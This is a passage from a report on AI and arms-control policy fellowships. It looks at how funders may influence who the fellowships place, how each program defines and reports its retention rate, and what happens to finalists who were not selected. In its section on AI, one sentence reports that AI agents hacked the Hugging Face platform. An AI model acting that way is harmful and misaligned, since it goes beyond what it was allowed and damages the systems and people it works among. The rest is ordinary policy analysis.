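It is also very hard for outsiders to tell what a fellow changed. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement with close ties to Open Philanthropy, support limits on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill, and Banks's office did not respond. Banks may have introduced it just because he was worried about China. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were skeptical of effective altruism, and the newspaper noted that some had published criticism of the movement's warnings about AI.

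Letting fellows choose their hosts, as both Scoville and Horizon do, keeps the program from sending people wherever a funder wants them. But fellows who care about the same issue will tend to apply to the same offices anyway. All three of Schumer's allies ended up with a Horizon fellow, which didn't require anyone to direct the placements.

Horizon has placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, by the Washington Examiner's count. That is decent evidence that it isn't working for a party. It is weaker evidence about whether the program advances a cause, since a cause can have supporters in both parties. For example, the offices of Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote joint letters on chips. Some critics will dismiss the numbers anyway. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, accused the effective altruism movement of hiring Republican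 lobbyists as cover, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The accusation wasn't about Horizon, but critics could easily extend it to Horizon's Republican placements.

Scoville's own safeguard is its ban on lobbying by fellows. The Scoville Fellowship's *Overview* still allows fellows to do research, writing and organizing for their hosts, and the hosts themselves can lobby. For example, a charity with a $500,000 budget can spend up to $100,000 a year on lobbying if it opts into a particular set of tax rules (Alliance for Justice, 2022). A Scoville fellow can therefore write a report that a colleague uses to lobby a senator's office. The ban keeps the fellow out of that meeting and keeps the program from paying directly for lobbying. It would be almost no safeguard for a fellow working in the senator's office, because lobbyists would be trying to influence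 that fellow.

### When a program can select for commitment

Scoville's preference for applicants with a record of activism resembles what critics accuse AI programs of. It is easier to defend because the program states the preference publicly, and its fellows go to organizations that already work for peace and security and would gain little from someone who doesn't care about those issues. Scoville also reports each fellow's activities to the foundations that fund it and encourages fellows to produce documents that funders can see. This is ordinary accountability at a nonprofit, but similar reports from a Senate office would give donors information about the senator's work that other people don't have.

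The same reasoning would have applied to most of Open Philanthropy's first cohort. A think tank that studies catastrophic risk can reasonably want a junior researcher who takes the subject seriously, and Open Philanthropy was open about its criterion. That criterion is harder to defend for the five fellows placed in agencies and the Senate. Members of Congress choose staff who share their politics, but they answer to voters for those choices. If a funder has already screened out applicants who disagree with its priorities, the member chooses from a narrower group and may not know it.

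A program can avoid this by selecting government fellows for their knowledge of AI and interest in public service, without considering their views on which risks matter most. It would also have to recruit widely. Open Philanthropy promoted its 2021 fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a program that finds most of its applicants there will get many people with similar priorities, even if it never asks what their priorities are.

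Programs that do want to promote a viewpoint can say so. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offers congressional staff six weeks of sessions that examine AI through a "market-oriented lens". The participants already work for Congress, so R Street can make its case to them without choosing who works there.

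## Judging results and keeping people in the field

Even funders who leave fellows alone will want to know what the fellows do after the program. Programs usually report a retention rate, the share of former fellows who work in policy. Horizon's is above 90%. TechCongress's is either 27% or 67%, depending on which jobs count.

### What each program counts

The Scoville Fellowship reports that a majority of former fellows go on working for public-interest organizations or in government, but it gives no exact figure. Its *Impact* page counts 222 fellowships up to about mid-2024, of which 134 went to women, and 129 fellows with a graduate degree. A law degree, for example, is weak evidence that a former fellow still works on peace and security.

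According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, its 2025 call for applications, 100% of alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service jobs or to graduate programs. The same call put the share in full-time policy and government roles at more than 90%, so the rest had presumably gone back to school. The 2026 call, which Binghamton University reposted, repeats the second figure but omits the first. This does not show that Horizon's rate fell, because the two figures measure different things. Neither call explains how soon after the fellowship Horizon counts people, or whether a policy job at an AI company would qualify.

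By December 2025, TechCongress had placed 130 fellows, 35 of whom had become full-time congressional staff, according to its report *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). TechCongress (2025) also gave a broader figure, reporting that two-thirds of its alumni work in "public sector and social impact spaces". Its example was Victoria Houed, a 2020 fellow who went to the philanthropic group Schmidt Futures and later directed AI policy in a federal economic office. Most funders would be delighted with that career, but the count of congressional staff doesn't include it.

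Reported retention rates vary widely among fellowships for technologists inside government. U.S. Digital Corps' *Celebrating largest ever Digital Corps graduating cohort* reports that 87% of the program's 2026 graduates are in full-time government jobs. Sarah Schacht studied three older programs and found that only 17% of fellows were still in government two jobs later, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*.

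| Program | Reported rate | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Scoville | A majority | Working for a public-interest organization or government |
| Horizon, 2025 call | 100% | Full-time policy or public service job, or graduate program |
| Horizon, 2025 and 2026 calls | Over 90% | Full-time policy or government job |
| TechCongress | 35 of 130 (27%) | Became full-time congressional staff |
| TechCongress | Two-thirds | Working in the public sector or "social impact" |
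| U.S. Digital Corps, 2026 class | 87% | Continuing in a full-time government job |
| Code for America, Presidential Innovation Fellows and Fuse Corps, 2010s | 76 of 438 (17%) | Still in government two jobs after the fellowship |

These numbers shouldn't be used to rank the programs, because they define success differently. Horizon's figure includes alumni who take jobs at think tanks, while the 35 TechCongress alumni don't include people in the same kind of job. When the fellows are counted matters as much. The Digital Corps counted its fellows as they graduated, when a program's rate is likely to be highest. Schacht looked two jobs later, and couldn't trace a surprising number of people online even a year after they left, so the 17% may be too low.

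Outside evaluators have mostly asked fellows and hosts what they thought of the program. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven supervisors. Seven of the fellows had used letters from members of Congress to press agencies or companies, but only two had worked on bills. Fellows could take on significant responsibility within two months, which is encouraging for programs that last less than a year. But Shorr wasn't trying to judge TechCongress's performance, and put suggestions for improving the program in a separate confidential report.

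Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for donors, comes closer to assessing the fellowship's effect. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but it thought it was too early to evaluate the effect on careers with confidence. People who have just got a job through a program tend to credit the program, and rejected applicants might have given a different account.

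### Retention and effect

In a hypothetical program with 35 fellows, 90% of them, or about 31 people, stay in policy. If 60% of the 35, or 21 people, would have entered policy without the program, it has added about 10 people. That increase is the counterfactual effect, which is what a funder is paying for.

The result depends heavily on the share of fellows who would have entered policy anyway, which programs leave out. The same program added 21 people if that share is 30%, but only three or four if it is 80%. Open Philanthropy's first cohort cost about $191,000 per fellow. At that price, the hypothetical program spends about $210,000 for each fellow who stays but nearly $640,000 for each person it adds.

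A program can raise its retention rate by choosing people who were already headed for careers in the field. Scoville's preference for activists probably has this effect, as does Horizon's preference for people who have already studied a technology in depth. Scoville also prefers applicants without much Washington experience, which has the opposite effect. Some of these fellows may find that they dislike policy work and leave, but fewer of them would have entered the field without the fellowship. Dropping this preference would probably make the program worse, even if it raised retention.

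Even a good estimate of how many people a fellowship adds to the field would be incomplete. A fellow who would have reached the same job three years later has still gained three years. But a fellow may also take a job that an equally good applicant would have filled.

### Following the finalists who missed out

The obvious way to estimate the missing number is to see what happens to people who almost became fellows. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) did this for four US public sector programs, including the Presidential Management Fellows Program, a route into federal agencies. It used public professional profiles to follow 2,141 fellows and finalists for up to nine years after they applied. The finalists had reached the last stage but received either no offer or no placement.

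Finalists and fellows may differ from the start, so the study compared how much government employment changed in each group over the same years. This accounts for fixed differences between the groups, but not for the possibility that selectors are good at spotting people whose careers are about to advance quickly.

In the year after the program, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then narrowed but remained eight years after the fellowship began. This comparison with finalists is much better evidence than any retention rate. The study also found that 57% of finalists worked in government at some point in the years afterward, so a fellowship that takes credit for every alum in government overstates its effect.

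The 30 points may not carry over to AI fellowships. The programs in the study placed people in government for one or two years, and some agencies could hire them directly at the end. A Scoville fellow at an advocacy group can't be hired that way. A program with good results can also lose political support. The Trump administration has dismantled the Presidential Management Fellows Program, according to Harvard Kennedy School's interview with Linos.

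AI programs could make the same comparison fairly cheaply. Moore told Bannan that TechCongress typically gets 200 to 300 applications per cycle, so it should have plenty of applicants who were nearly selected. It would need to ask finalists for permission to contact them later, decide in advance which jobs count, and check on fellows and rejected finalists at the same intervals. Drawing lots when two finalists are almost tied would make the comparison more reliable.

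Small cohorts make this comparison less precise. With 35 fellows and 35 finalists, the 30-point gap in the invented example would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so one cohort could reveal a large effect but not a modest one. Scoville rejects only about four people per cycle after interviews, so it would need more than four years to accumulate 35 such finalists.

### What became of Scoville fellows

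People in arms control have had decades to see what fellows go on to do. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Scoville Fellows* (2015) includes an account of Daryl Kimball, who became a fellow at Physicians for Social Responsibility in fall 1989. Kimball joined its staff within a year and led its successful push for legislation to halt US nuclear testing. In 2001, Kimball became executive director of the Arms Control Association.

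Kelsey Davenport started at that association as a fellow in fall 2011 and by mid-2015 was its director for nonproliferation policy. Davenport is grateful to have learned from Kimball how to move from academic work to advocacy. Kimball's 1989 fellowship therefore helped train another fellow 22 years later, an effect that retention rates don't measure.

Felicia Wong, a fellow at the same association in fall 1988, taught high school history, earned a PhD and worked in the White House. By 2015 she was running the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank on economic and social policy. Scoville can fairly count her career as public-interest work, though a funder who cared only about nuclear weapons would not count it as a success. Four of the ten alumni Carnegie profiled had jobs that dealt directly with weapons or their spread. Carnegie helped start the fellowship and chose whom to profile, so the ten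 are probably more impressive than the average fellow.

People in these careers had to keep working through long periods when few people in power were interested. In *It's an interesting time to work on nuclear issues*, Albertson (2024) recalls starting as an analyst of Russia's nuclear forces about twenty years earlier, when the United States was focused on Iraq and Afghanistan and senior officials paid little attention to the subject. A field needs people who will stay through such periods because it can't train experts quickly when attention returns.

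By mid-2024, Scoville fellows had worked at 41 organizations, of which only 25 were still partners. Many of the others had closed or given up their Washington offices. People who want a long career in arms control should therefore expect to change employers, sometimes involuntarily.

### After the largest funder left

The MacArthur Foundation was the largest foundation in the nuclear field when it decided to leave. Its *Nuclear Challenges* reports funding of $460 million over three decades, another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, and $30 million for a final phase. The foundation's *Hard choices and inspiring creativity* explains that it stopped because it saw no "line of sight" to its strategy's ambitious goals in the time it had set. The program ended in 2024. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* estimates that MacArthur had supplied roughly 30% of philanthropic money for reducing nuclear risk,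 and that such funding from all donors now totals $40–50 million a year.

In that final phase, MacArthur gave 13 groups $5.5 million to bring new people and organizations into the field, while withdrawing money that might have paid for the newcomers' next jobs. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which draws on interviews with 68 people, found mixed progress. Some newcomers got staff jobs, published articles and spoke at events. But a few grantees had noticed that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers struggled to establish themselves.

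This testimony comes from a small community, and some of it from groups that had just lost a grant, but people closer to the entry level describe something similar. According to the Scoville Peace Fellowship's *The case for more fun in the nuke field* (2026), nonproliferation groups are "generally not hiring much", and their teams often include only one or two people under 27. Recruiting better fellows can't fix this, because someone else has to pay them when the fellowship ends.

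Scoville itself got relatively little from MacArthur. MacArthur Foundation's *Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship* lists four grants totaling $560,000, three of them from the 1990s. The last grant, $200,000 in 2022, supported the fellowship's diversity efforts for two and a half years.

The Scoville Fellowship lists four fellows for fall 2024, three for each of the next two terms and two for spring 2026. Those four classes average three fellows, the same as the program's long-run average. The list stops before the fall 2026 class, so it's too early to call the drop a decline or blame it on MacArthur's exit.

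### What is different about AI

Twelve years is a long time to wait for a leader in AI policy. In late June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Horizon takes a year from application to first day, which is too slow for events like these, so a program that wants results soon should place experienced people. But Davenport was directing policy within four years, and a junior fellow's understanding of how Washington works will probably stay useful longer than knowledge of current models.

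AI fellowships have far more money than Scoville ever had. Horizon alone received about $10 million a year in grants between 2022 and 2024, at least a fifth of what philanthropy now spends on nuclear risk worldwide. That makes it possible to support fellows after the fellowship as well as during it. But 39% of Horizon's grant money came from one couple's foundation, a larger share than MacArthur provided to the nuclear field. If that foundation changed its strategy, Horizon could lose much of its funding, and some of the think tanks that hire its alumni might lose money at the same time, because the foundation funds them too.

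AI fellows can also earn much more elsewhere, and one former TechCongress fellow told Shorr that returning to public service would mean a significant pay cut. In the study of finalists, the main alternative to government was education and academia. For AI specialists, the main alternative is more likely to be an AI company, so programs should report company jobs separately, including those on policy teams.

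Some fellows who would accept lower pay still miss out on government jobs because they start looking too late. Schacht advised starting the search six to eight months before the fellowship ends. A Horizon junior fellow on a six-month term would have to start on the first day or earlier.

Keeping fellows in the field also depends on whether there are jobs for them. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that, as of October 2026, Moran was recruiting an AI fellow for the Congress that starts in January 2027. It appeared to be the only case of a House member directly hiring personal staff to work solely on AI. By then TechCongress had been placing technologists in Congress for a decade, partly to persuade offices to create permanent jobs for them. Moran's decision shows that a member can want a dedicated AI staffer enough to hire one, but the job is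 a fellowship, not a permanent position.

Congressional offices hire technologists, as long as they will cover other subjects too. None of the five TechCongress fellows who joined congressional staffs in 2025 was assigned only AI. One, in Senator Cynthia Lummis' office, handles AI along with export controls and permits for data centers. Another covers technology, labor and trade for Representative Jan Schakowsky. An AI fellow who wants to stay in Congress should use the fellowship to learn a second subject.

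Committee staff have most of the technical knowledge in Congress, and they brief members and their aides. Committee jobs suit specialists better, but the majority party hires most of the staff, so an expert who does good work can still lose the job after an election. Moran isn't on the committees that matter most for AI legislation, so having his own adviser is more useful to him. Other members in that position may also decide they need one, and Irwin reports that some are expected to follow.
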